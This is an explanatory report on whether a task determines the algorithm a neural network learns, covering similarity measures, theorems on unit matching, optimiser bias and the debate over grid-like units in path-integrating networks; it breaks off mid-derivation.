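# Whether a task determines the algorithm a neural network learns, and how claims of convergence get overstated

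## What it means for a task to determine an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a large formula built from layers of simple units. Training adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs are close to the desired ones, but nobody specifies the steps the trained network uses to get from input to output. Researchers who look inside separately trained networks often find similar internals. Some have concluded that the task determines the algorithm, so any system that does the task well enough, perhaps including a brain, will work the same way inside. Whether that follows depends on what counts as the task and what kind of similarity the researchers have found.

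Good performance on a task doesn't show which algorithm a program uses. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and slides each into place among those already sorted. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and interleaves the results. Both produce the same output for every list, but they reach it through different steps. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, merge sort passes through 3, 4, 1, 2, which insertion sort never does. They also differ in speed. On a reversed list of 1,000 items, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000. Adding a time limit can therefore rule out insertion sort for long lists, even though the required output stays the same.

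*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference using terms from the vision scientist David Marr. The "computational" level is what a system computes, and the "algorithmic" level is the steps it takes to compute it.

### Two research programmes

Neuroscientists came to the inference through goal-driven modelling. They pick a task that a brain area plausibly serves, such as recognising objects, train a network on it, and compare the network's activity with recordings from the brain. Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo set out the approach in a 2016 article on goal-driven deep learning models of sensory cortex. If the match is good, the neurons seem to respond as they do because the task requires it. Researchers have reasoned the same way about grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places that form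 a hexagonal lattice across its environment. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, go further and argue that certain networks are mechanistic models of the brain, provided that the mapping from model to brain follows the principles scientists already use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Much of researchers' confidence in this programme comes from the contravariance principle, the thesis that the harder a task is, the fewer and more similar its solutions are.

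Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether neural networks that start from different random weights and reach similar accuracy also learn the same features. They trained four copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a core of shared features, along with others that only one network had learned. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed three founding claims for the study of circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out one behaviour. One of these claims, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They offered it as speculation. Their evidence, which they called "anecdotal", was mainly that four image classifiers of different design had units that detect curves and units that detect a border between coarse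 and fine detail.

Some of those low-level features also formed in models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. This is good evidence that the features are common, but it counts somewhat against the claim that the task produces them, because a feature that forms under either set of labels is unlikely to depend on either set in particular. All these networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and all of them learned from photographs. The architecture or the statistics of photographs might explain curve detectors as well as the task could.

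### What the task includes

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. It uses "task" to mean only the objective, which measures how well the network performs on the data. In this report, "task" means the objective and the data together, because a network trained on photographs has to do quite different things from one trained on random dots, even if the objective is the same.

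Several other choices then stand outside the task, though papers often fold them into it:

- the architecture, or how many units there are and how they connect;
- the output format, or how the network must express its answer (a position might come out as two coordinates, or as a choice among numbered squares);
- regularisation, meaning extra pressures during training such as a penalty on large weights;
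- the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, along with its step size and the random values from which it starts.

If a hundred networks trained with the same objective, data and other settings end up alike, the experiment shows that the combination determines the result. To attribute the similarity to the task, one has to hold the objective and data fixed, vary everything else, and find that the networks still end up alike.

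Such care is needed because of inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that perform equally well. Suppose a learner has seen the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x fits them exactly, and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), but at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. If the learner settles on the line, that preference came from the learner, since the data fit both. A fourth point at a new value of x would distinguish the line from the curve. But insertion sort and merge sort always give the same output, so no further examples of sorted lists could distinguish them, and if a learner ended up with one of the two, its inductive bias would be the only reason.

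Simon and colleagues count common inductive biases and common representations among the "universal phenomena" of deep learning, and observe that such phenomena have appeared more and more as the field converged on best practices. Networks may therefore have similar internals because people now build and train them in much the same way, rather than because the task determines the algorithm.

### Five claims of rising strength

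"These two systems do it the same way" can mean at least five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Equal performance | Similar outputs on the same inputs, unfamiliar ones included |
| The same information is decodable | A simple readout, fitted to each system's activity, recovers the same variable on new inputs |
| Linear match | A linear map predicts one system's activity from the other's on new inputs |
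| Unit match | Individual units in one system pair off with individual units in the other |
| The same causal mechanism | Changes to corresponding components alter the outputs in corresponding ways, as the proposed algorithm predicts |

Systems can perform equally well and have very different internals, as the sorting programs show. It is also easy to overestimate how similarly two networks perform. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, warns that close agreement may only reflect easy test inputs, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out differences. Disagreement is more informative, because if two networks' outputs clearly differ, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap.

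A network may not use information that can be decoded from it. For example, if a unit tracks the brightness of a picture but all its outgoing weights are zero, a readout can recover brightness from the unit perfectly even though the network doesn't use it. Sharing one variable also doesn't give two systems a linear match, because both can encode brightness and have nothing else in common.

A linear match can hold between two systems without any correspondence between their units. Suppose one system has two units with activities *a* and *b*, and another has two units with activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each pair predicts the other exactly, yet no unit in one is a copy of a unit in the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls the linear match weak alignment and the unit match strong alignment.

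Real networks show the same gap. Li and colleagues compared four classifiers with the same architecture, data, objective and optimiser. The classifiers differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. Yet for 17% of the first-layer units in one network, no unit in a second network had a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. This may be because, as Li and colleagues suggest, one network uses six units for faces where another uses five, leaving one unmatched. When they used several units in one network to predict each unit in the other, the first two layers matched much better, and on average 4.7 units were enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the deeper layers even an unrestricted linear map predicted poorly, and they could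 not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had failed.

Units matched between two networks may still do different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which could correlate strongly over a set of photographs but would respond differently to a picture of a fur coat. They argue that to show two networks share a circuit, one would have to establish that the same features form in both, over several layers, and then that the same pattern of weights connects those features.

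The claims are ranked by how hard they are to establish, and only part of the ranking follows from logic. An exact unit match implies a linear match, since reshuffling units is a linear operation. An exact linear match implies that any variable that can be read out linearly from the predicted system can also be read out linearly from the predicting one. But the causal claim, which ranks highest, does not imply a unit match, because two networks could run the same algorithm while mixing its variables differently across their units.

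### The measures

Most of the measures start from a table of activity with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each unit. The table is *R* for one system and *R′* for the other, and every column is shifted to have mean zero. The definitions of the first four measures follow Klabunde and colleagues.

**Linear regression** asks how well a linear map *W* turns one table into the other:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert R' - RW \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R' \rVert_F^2}$$

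The double bars with a subscript F and a square stand for the sum of all squared entries, and a score of 1 means perfect prediction. Neural predictivity, the usual score for models of the brain, is a related measure that tests a fitted mapping on recorded responses to new stimuli. A regression score does not depend on which units carry the information, or on anything in *R* that the prediction does not need. A system with more information can therefore predict one with less without the reverse being true. When there are at least as many independent units as inputs, a linear map can fit any target, and only testing on new inputs guards against this.

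**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares two systems without fitting a map between them. For each system, it measures how similar the activity patterns are for every pair of N inputs, which gives N(N − 1)/2 numbers. It then correlates the two lists of numbers. The method came from neuroscience and suits comparisons where nobody knows which unit corresponds to which neuron. It ignores individual units, and its result depends on the chosen similarity measure and on the stimuli. If every red object in the set is round and every blue one is square, a system that responds to colour and a system that responds to shape can look identical.

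**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** likewise compares patterns of similarity among inputs. In its common linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} R' \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert_F \, \lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert_F}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a system's activity or scaling all of it by the same factor makes no difference to the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. Take two uncorrelated units of equal variance and multiply the second by ten. Regression still gives a perfect score between the old pair and the new, while linear CKA drops to about 0.71. The directions in which activity varies most dominate the result, so CKA can overlook a variable that matters to the output but varies little.

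**Unit matching by permutation** looks for the reordering of one system's units that best lines them up with the other's, and reports the average correlation between partners:

$$\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \mathrm{corr}\big(R_{j},\, R'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here D is the number of units, *R*ⱼ is the activity of unit *j* over all inputs, and π assigns each unit a distinct partner. The strict version pairs every unit, even when the match is poor, so it understates the similarity between two networks that spread the same feature over different numbers of units. Like the other three measures, it does not capture how a unit's activity is computed or how later layers use it.

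**Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA)** is for recurrent networks, whose state at one moment feeds into their state at the next. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed it because the computation in such a network lies in how the state moves, and the shape of the path can mislead. The method records activity over time, extends each snapshot with a number of earlier ones, and fits a matrix *A* that predicts the next extended snapshot from the present one. It then compares the two systems' matrices after the best possible rotation *C* (reflections included):

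$$d = \min_{C \in O(n)} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F$$

Ostrow and colleagues tested dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) on 240 networks trained to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Each network had eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, one for each possible memory. A geometric comparison grouped the networks by architecture, whereas the DSA distances between them were close to zero. The researchers also tested the converse case, using three systems that make decisions by different strategies. They chose inputs that made the systems' average paths indistinguishable, and DSA still told the systems apart.

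DSA also has weaknesses. *InputDSA* points out that it ignores the effect of inputs, so two similar systems may look different merely because they receive different inputs. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) object to aligning systems by rotation. They say two systems perform the same computation when a relabelling *h* of states turns one into the other. Relabelling after a step of the first system, *f*, must give the same state as relabelling before a step of the second, *g*, so that *h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). Some of these relabellings do not show up as rotations, and some rotations correspond to no relabelling. Two systems can therefore have a small DSA distance without performing the same computation, or a large one despite performing it. Their alternative searches only among alignments that a relabelling could produce, but the user has to supply the candidates, and in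 their tests the candidates always included the right one.

**Intervention on components** differs from all of these because the researcher changes something instead of only recording it. One can set a unit's activity to zero, overwrite it with the value it takes on another input, or edit a weight. The quantity of interest is the change in output,

$$\Delta = f(x \mid h \leftarrow h') - f(x)$$

where *h* is the component's normal activity on input *x* and *h′* the substitute. Olah and colleagues make this a test of understanding: anyone who has understood a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it works, and got units that behaved much like the originals.

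A single intervention can mislead. Removing a component may change nothing because a backup takes over, and substituting a value can put the network into a state that no real input produces. The result applies only to the components and inputs tested. To claim that two systems share a mechanism, researchers have to carry out corresponding interventions on both. This is practical with two artificial networks but far harder with a living brain, and comparisons of models with brains commonly rely on regression and RSA.

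## The argument that hard tasks leave few solutions

A close match between a network's activity and a brain's is better evidence of a shared algorithm if the task has few solutions. The contravariance principle implies that hard tasks have few solutions. Cao and Yamins begin their case for the principle by defining what makes one task harder than another.

Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Task A then has all of B's constraints and possibly more, so it cannot have more solutions than B. They compare sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background. If one shape is larger, a network could tell them apart by adding up the dark pixels, which would not work on the photographs. They advise neuroscientists to use realistic, difficult tasks from the start, because simplified tasks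 allow spurious solutions.

They acknowledge that the principle is a tautology, but the tautology is only that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one. It does not follow that the remaining solutions are more alike. Suppose 100 networks solve B, 98 of them in nearly the same way and two in ways unlike the rest or each other. If only those two also solve A, the harder task has fewer solutions, but they are less alike on average. In sorting, the time limit that excludes insertion sort still allows both merge sort and heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree and repeatedly removes the largest. The definition also ranks two tasks only when every solution to one solves the other, so it cannot be used to decide whether recognising objects is harder than keeping track of one's position.

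One of Cao and Yamins's two further reasons to expect similar solutions comes from the philosophy of science, where realists argue that it would be a miracle for a false theory to make many difficult predictions correctly. The philosopher Ronald Giere gives the example of DNA. A molecule with the proposed structure would very probably produce the spots seen on X-ray photographs, and one with a very different structure probably would not. Cao and Yamins reason the same way about networks that learned only from labelled photographs but predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to new images.

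This argument holds only if the wrong models predict neural responses worse. Cao and Yamins point out that untrained networks, shallower networks and layers corresponding to the wrong brain area all did significantly worse. These controls show that the prediction is not trivial, but not that the task is responsible for it. That would also require showing that networks with the same architecture do worse when trained on other objectives.

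Their other reason is evolutionary. Evolution and training both adjust a system until it performs well, and if a task forces a certain design, separate lineages should each arrive at it, as several did with fins. Cao and Yamins expect models to resemble the brain if only one solution was possible or if several lineages converged on similar ones, but not if different solutions were possible and history happened to produce just one. A biologist who finds a single design in nature may be unable to tell whether it was the only one possible or just the one that arose. Cao and Yamins accept that limited genetic resources or rigid development could preserve a structure even when the task is undemanding.

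### From a linear match to a unit match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi formalized part of this argument as theorems. They consider networks in which each layer computes one weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs per unit and applies the same nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice is the ReLU, max(*t*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

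The ReLU makes it matter which units carry the information. Suppose network A has two units with sums *z*₁ and *z*₂, and network B has the same two sums rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Before the ReLU, the two networks have a perfect linear match. Here is what happens on three inputs:

| A's sums | A after the ReLU | B's sums | B after the ReLU |
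|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (0.71, −2.12) | (0.71, 0) |
| (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2.83) | (0, 0) |
| (2, −3) | (2, 0) | (−0.71, −3.54) | (0, 0) |

A's outputs are the same on all three inputs, while B's change between the first and the second. If B's next layer puts any weight on *u*₁, that layer's activity will change too, and no linear map from A's next layer can reproduce the change.

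The general proof works in the same way. As the sums vary, A's outputs have kinks (sudden changes of slope) only along the lines *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 0, while B's have them only along *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 0 and *z*₁ = *z*₂. An invertible linear map can't remove a kink or move it to another line. So if the networks match linearly at this layer and the next, their kinks must lie on the same lines. Two linear functions that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other, so each unit in A is a rescaled copy of a unit in B.

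This works only if the kink makes a difference. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis "used" if some of the task's inputs make its sum positive and others make it negative, and if the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. A unit whose sum is positive on every input passes the sum on unchanged, so its ReLU has no effect. Yamins and Nayebi also require each unit they count to have a different kink.

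They then measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the number of used axes it requires:

$$m(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \text{some network with at most } k \text{ used axes in the layer has loss} \le \varepsilon\}$$

Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and the minimum is over all networks with the same overall architecture. The theorem is that if A reaches loss ε, and A and B match linearly at two adjacent layers, then at least *m* of the *d* units in A's earlier layer each have a distinct partner in B.

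In a layer of 100 units, at least 60 must have partners if the task has *m* = 60. If *m* = 5, at least five must, and the other 95 may have none. A network might use 80 units on a task that requires only five, and all 80 would have partners if the linear match held at both layers, but the task would account for only five of them.

The theorem assumes that the two networks already match linearly, so it does not explain why they do. Also, *m* depends on the architecture and the acceptable loss as well as the task. A deeper network trained on the same photographs and objective might need to use fewer units in a particular layer.

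Real networks never match perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version:

$$\text{matched share} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d} - \frac{\left(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega_{1} + \omega_{2}\right)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the linear fits at the two layers, *W* is the matrix of weights between those layers in B, and κ depends on how closely two units must agree to count as partners. As the fits improve, the bound approaches *m*/*d*. But the proof shows only that κ is greater than zero, and nobody has calculated it for a real architecture. If κ is very small, the bound may guarantee nothing even when the linear fits are good.

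### Carrying agreement upstream

The second main result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes a linear match only at the last layer compared. The name comes from an observation by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and compared them layer by layer. The copies were close to a linear match just before each nonlinearity, matched less closely just after it, and were close to a linear match again at the next layer's sums.

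The proof works backwards through the network. Suppose two networks match linearly at some layer. Each network's activity there is a weighted sum of ReLUs applied to the previous layer's units, so the two sums are the same function of the input, up to a linear map. If every unit contributes a kink that no other unit in its network can produce, each kink in one sum must appear in the other, and the units that produce them can be paired. The previous layer then matches unit by unit, which implies a linear match, so the same argument applies to the layer before it.

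Small errors can grow along the way. In the approximate version,

$$\text{matched share} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^2 \prod L^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d}$$

where *e* is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree (1 being exact), and each *L* limits how much an error can grow in one step back. Suppose *e* = 0.1, θ = 0.9, *d* = 100 and every *L* is 2. One layer back, at least 96% of the units have partners. Three layers back the guarantee has fallen to 36%, and at four layers the bound is negative and therefore empty. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a good match at the output need not guarantee much deep inside a network.

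### Testing the assumptions

Zippering needs both networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. Two identical units break this condition, because the next layer can divide its weight between them in any proportion without changing the result. A pair of opposite units can also break it, since max(*t*, 0) − max(−*t*, 0) = *t*, and the two kinks cancel to leave a straight line. Standard training does not prevent either arrangement. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, but they leave the question of how minimal brains and trained networks are to future work.

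The assumption about the last layer is also stronger than it looks, because two models can be equally accurate without satisfying it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that give every input and every label a vector and assign higher probability to labels whose vectors fit the input's better. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their last-layer representations must match up to a linear transformation.

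Two models can give nearly the same probabilities even when their representations don't match linearly. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models that differed in which labels were neighbours, then lengthened the label vectors so that each model gave almost all the probability to one label. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their representations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001. Both models gave the same label the most probability, and the tiny probabilities of the other labels hardly affected the divergence even though they determined how the representation was arranged. Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect loss on the training data without matching linearly.

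Nielsen and colleagues found something similar when they trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but one network placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55. Both networks had only two units in their last hidden layer, far fewer than usual, and their output probabilities differed considerably. The experiment shows that two networks can reach nearly equal loss without matching linearly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks.

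Zippering has exceptions even for minimal networks that agree at the last layer. One could try to build an exception by adding a block of layers that has no overall effect, placing it before a useful module in one network and after that module in the other. The outputs would match, but corresponding layers would hold different representations. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, among minimal networks, any such exceptions occupy a set of measure zero in the space of possible weights. A line has measure zero in a plane, so a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it. But training does not choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training would tend to reach the exceptions, though they have not shown that it avoids them.

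### How many units real networks need

If *m* were tiny compared with the width of a layer, the first theorem would guarantee very little. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it probably isn't. *m* has to be compared with the number of units in a layer, which is much smaller than the number of weights, even though large networks have far more weights than they need. A standard vision transformer, for example, has 3,072 units in each hidden layer and has to handle an enormous variety of images. They also point out that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

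The evidence from larger models is weaker than it seems. By definition, *m* comes from the smallest network that can solve the task, even if training would never find it. Larger models may do better partly because they are easier to train. If so, a much narrower network could also solve the task, and *m* could be well below the larger models' width. Yamins and Nayebi propose estimating *m* by removing units or by retraining networks with narrower layers. Retraining can show that a narrow layer is enough, but if it fails, the cause may be the training rather than the task.

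In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, the unit match does not extend to the residual stream, the running vector passed from block to block. Each block computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. No nonlinearity acts on the residual stream one coordinate at a time, so no kinks fix its axes. In an idealised transformer, one can mix all the coordinates with an invertible matrix, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs.

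Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect only a linear match in the residual stream. They expect matching units inside the blocks, in the layers that apply a nonlinearity to each unit, and matching attention heads, which move information between input positions. This could explain why Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, who compared coordinates of the residual stream, found strong linear matches between vision transformers but little sign of matching units. The theory can also be tested this way, because if linearly matched transformers turned out to have no matching units inside their blocks either, at least one of the theorem's conditions would not hold for them.

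### What a capable agent has to represent

Another approach is to ask what information any successful system must have, whatever its architecture. Results of this kind are called selection theorems. According to LessWrong's *Selection Theorems*, such a theorem describes the kind of agent that a broad class of environments will select for, and need not describe the selection process itself.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several for agents that act under uncertainty. The agent faces a series of bets: if it takes certain actions, will a certain observation follow? Its regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that it misses. If the event has probability *p* and the agent picks the worse side of the bet with probability *w*, then

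$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{4g}{1+2g}, \qquad g = \left|p - \tfrac12\right|$$

If an event has probability 0.8, an agent that bets against it a tenth of the time succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%, a relative shortfall, or regret, of 0.075.

Two histories can end in the same observation but leave the event with different probabilities, say 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way after both, and its average regret will be 0.375 however it bets. An agent that does better on such pairs must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. Nayebi's theorem doesn't require perfect play or a particular architecture, so it is good evidence that a task can determine part of what a system represents.

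Low regret implies more when the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. Nayebi considers bets on how often an action will lead to a given state in *n* attempts. An outsider could estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error that shrinks as *n* grows and regret falls. But when *n* = 1, an agent can do well without an accurate model.

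But the theorems leave a lot undetermined. An agent that makes every simple bet perfectly need not represent the exact probabilities, since the right bet is the same at 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover the probabilities, one has to offer the agent choices between a bet on the event and lotteries with various known odds. Low regret also doesn't guarantee that an agent knows counterfactuals. It can know how two actions usually turn out without knowing what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had chosen the other. An agent can also succeed at all its tasks without drawing distinctions that those tasks never test.

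Nayebi does prove a form of convergence. If two agents' regret on the same bets approaches zero, and both are again assumed to be minimal, remembering only the distinctions the bets require, then their memory states correspond one to one. The correspondence can be any relabelling, so two agents could remember the same things in codes that no linear map connects. The theorem shows that the task determines what information a successful agent must keep, but it does not determine the algorithm the agent uses to compute and update its code for that information.

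### Training as the rival explanation

Perhaps tasks leave many solutions open and training selects similar ones. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), Ziyin and Chuang use a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) to show that this can happen. The platonic representation hypothesis is the conjecture that large models come to represent the world in the same way even when they learn from different kinds of data.

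A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network has infinitely many solutions, because multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix *T* and the next layer's by its inverse changes the activity between them but not the output. Almost all of these solutions are unaligned, meaning that the patterns of similarity among inputs differ from one network to another.

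Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser, updates the weights in finite steps using small random batches of examples. To a first approximation, it behaves as though it were minimising

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert^2$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient (how steeply the loss changes with the weights), and η is the step size. The second term is a preference that nobody put into the objective. Consider a network with one hidden unit and output *w*₂*w*₁*x*, where the best product of the two weights is 4. The weights (1, 4) and (2, 2) fit the data equally well. But because the labels are noisy, individual examples still pull on the weights, and the second term is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂². That sum is 17 for (1, 4) and only 8 for (2, 2), so SGD favours the balanced pair. In a wider network, the same preference settles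 how far the hidden activity stretches in each direction.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that at the minimum of this combined objective, any two such networks are perfectly aligned, up to rotation and overall scale. The networks can differ in width, depth and starting weights, and can receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. The task still matters, because the networks have to learn the same underlying mapping. But almost all solutions to the task are unaligned, and in this model the alignment comes entirely from the optimiser's implicit preference.

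This result also weakens the case for ignoring the exceptions to zippering. The aligned solutions have measure zero among all the solutions in Ziyin and Chuang's model, yet SGD selects them. So a set of weights having measure zero is not, by itself, a reason to think that training will avoid it.

Linear networks differ greatly from real ones. They have no kinks, so the argument about used axes cannot apply to them. In the model, every layer of one network aligns with every layer of the other, whereas in real image classifiers early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones. The proof also assumes that label noise is independent of the inputs. It shows that training can produce convergence without the task requiring it, but not that this happens in vision or language models.

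Experiments can test the two explanations against each other. If the optimiser is responsible, changing which solutions it tends to reach, while keeping the task fixed, should change the representation. Ziyin and Chuang note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to produce a different balance between layers than SGD does. If the task is responsible, such changes should matter little on hard tasks, and networks should become more alike as tasks get harder. Yamins and Nayebi support the last prediction by citing Ann Huang and colleagues' test of 3,400 recurrent networks. In that test, harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different.

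## Grid cells: whether training on path integration produces them

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. In mammals, two kinds of neuron seem to take part. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at one spot or a few scattered spots. A grid cell, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots that form a hexagonal lattice of equilateral triangles, so each spot has six equally distant neighbours.

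Grid cells fall into groups called modules. The cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The brain seems to set these spacings, since they don't depend on the room.

Adding up velocities has no obvious connection with hexagons. If networks trained only to path integrate developed hexagonal grids, that would be good evidence that the task forces a particular solution. The convergence would also be unusually strong, because individual units would behave like individual neurons. Between 2018 and 2023 several groups reported something close to this, and another group argued that the grids came from how the researchers had set up the networks' outputs.

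### The reports of emergence

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to compute a simulated animal's x- and y-coordinates from its speed and heading. After training, some units were active at places that formed a lattice. Others were active along one wall, like the border cells of the entorhinal cortex, or in parallel bands.

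The lattices differed from those of real grid cells. They tended to be rectangular in a square arena and were closer to triangular only in triangular and hexagonal arenas. A rat's grid cells usually form a triangular lattice even in a square box. The network's lattices also repeated only a few times and didn't have a range of spacings.

The task alone did not produce even these lattices. Cueva and Wei added random noise to the units, set the speed input to zero for much of the time (90% in their example) so the network had to hold its position in memory, and penalised the units' squared activity as a "metabolic cost". No grids appeared without the penalty. They reported this, and concluded that grid cells may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently.

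Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported hexagonal grids in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Their network had a recurrent layer of 128 units, of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), followed by a layer of 512 linear units. The outputs were simulated place cells and head-direction cells instead of coordinates. The target for place cell *i*, centred at μᵢ, was a Gaussian bump divided by the sum of all the cells' bumps:

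$$c_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Banino and colleagues trained their network with dropout, a form of regularisation that silenced a random half of the linear units at each time step. The trained network's average error after 15 seconds of movement was 16 cm, against 91 cm for an untrained one. They classed 129 of the 512 linear units, or 25%, as grid-like. The spacings of these units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, as in rodents. When they retrained the network 100 times, the share of grid-like units averaged 23% and varied little.

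Banino and colleagues found that the grids disappeared without regularisation, as in Cueva and Wei's experiment. They called dropout and the other regularisation "critical", yet wrote in the same paragraph that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Most of them worked at DeepMind, which announced that the units were "strikingly similar" to biological grid cells (DeepMind, 2018).

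### Whether the units were grids at all

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, doubted the resemblance between trained units and grid cells. Researchers usually measure it with a grid score. They correlate a map of where a unit is active with shifted copies of itself, then rotate the resulting picture and compare it with the unrotated one. A hexagonal pattern matches itself well after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and badly after 30, 90 or 150. The score is the weakest match at 60 or 120 degrees minus the strongest match at 30, 90 or 150.

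Random maps can also score well. Sorscher and colleagues generated random maps and removed the fine detail (low-pass filtering), which leaves a few smooth blobs. In a small arena, these can fall into a roughly six-sided arrangement by chance. The units from Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher than these maps. Banino and colleagues had used a different baseline, made by shuffling each unit's firing fields, so their figure of 25% depended on the choice of baseline. The comparison with random maps concerns the shape of the units' patterns and doesn't explain why their spacings clustered.

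Sorscher and colleagues did obtain regular hexagonal grids, in a simpler recurrent network of 4,096 units. They replaced the units' tanh nonlinearity, which can give negative activity, with the ReLU, which can't. They also put a small penalty on the recurrent weights, which helped the network keep track of its position beyond the walls of the training arena. And they changed the targets, subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one with the same centre:

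$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}} - \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}$$

with widths of 20 and 40 cm. This is a difference of softmaxes, a close relative of the difference of Gaussians. A target cell of this kind is active near its centre and falls below its baseline in a surrounding ring.

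### Why the shape of the target matters

The explanation comes from a theory that Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, first presented. It leaves movement out and treats the problem as one of fitting the targets. Suppose a hidden unit has activity *g*(*x*) at position *x*, and each output is a weighted copy of it, *wᵢg*(*x*). The aim is to find the map *g* that reproduces the place-cell targets with the least squared error. Once the weights have their best values and *g* has a fixed overall size, this is the same as maximising

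$$\sum_{x,x'} g(x)\,C(x,x')\,g(x'), \qquad C(x,x') = \sum_i p_i(x)\,p_i(x')$$

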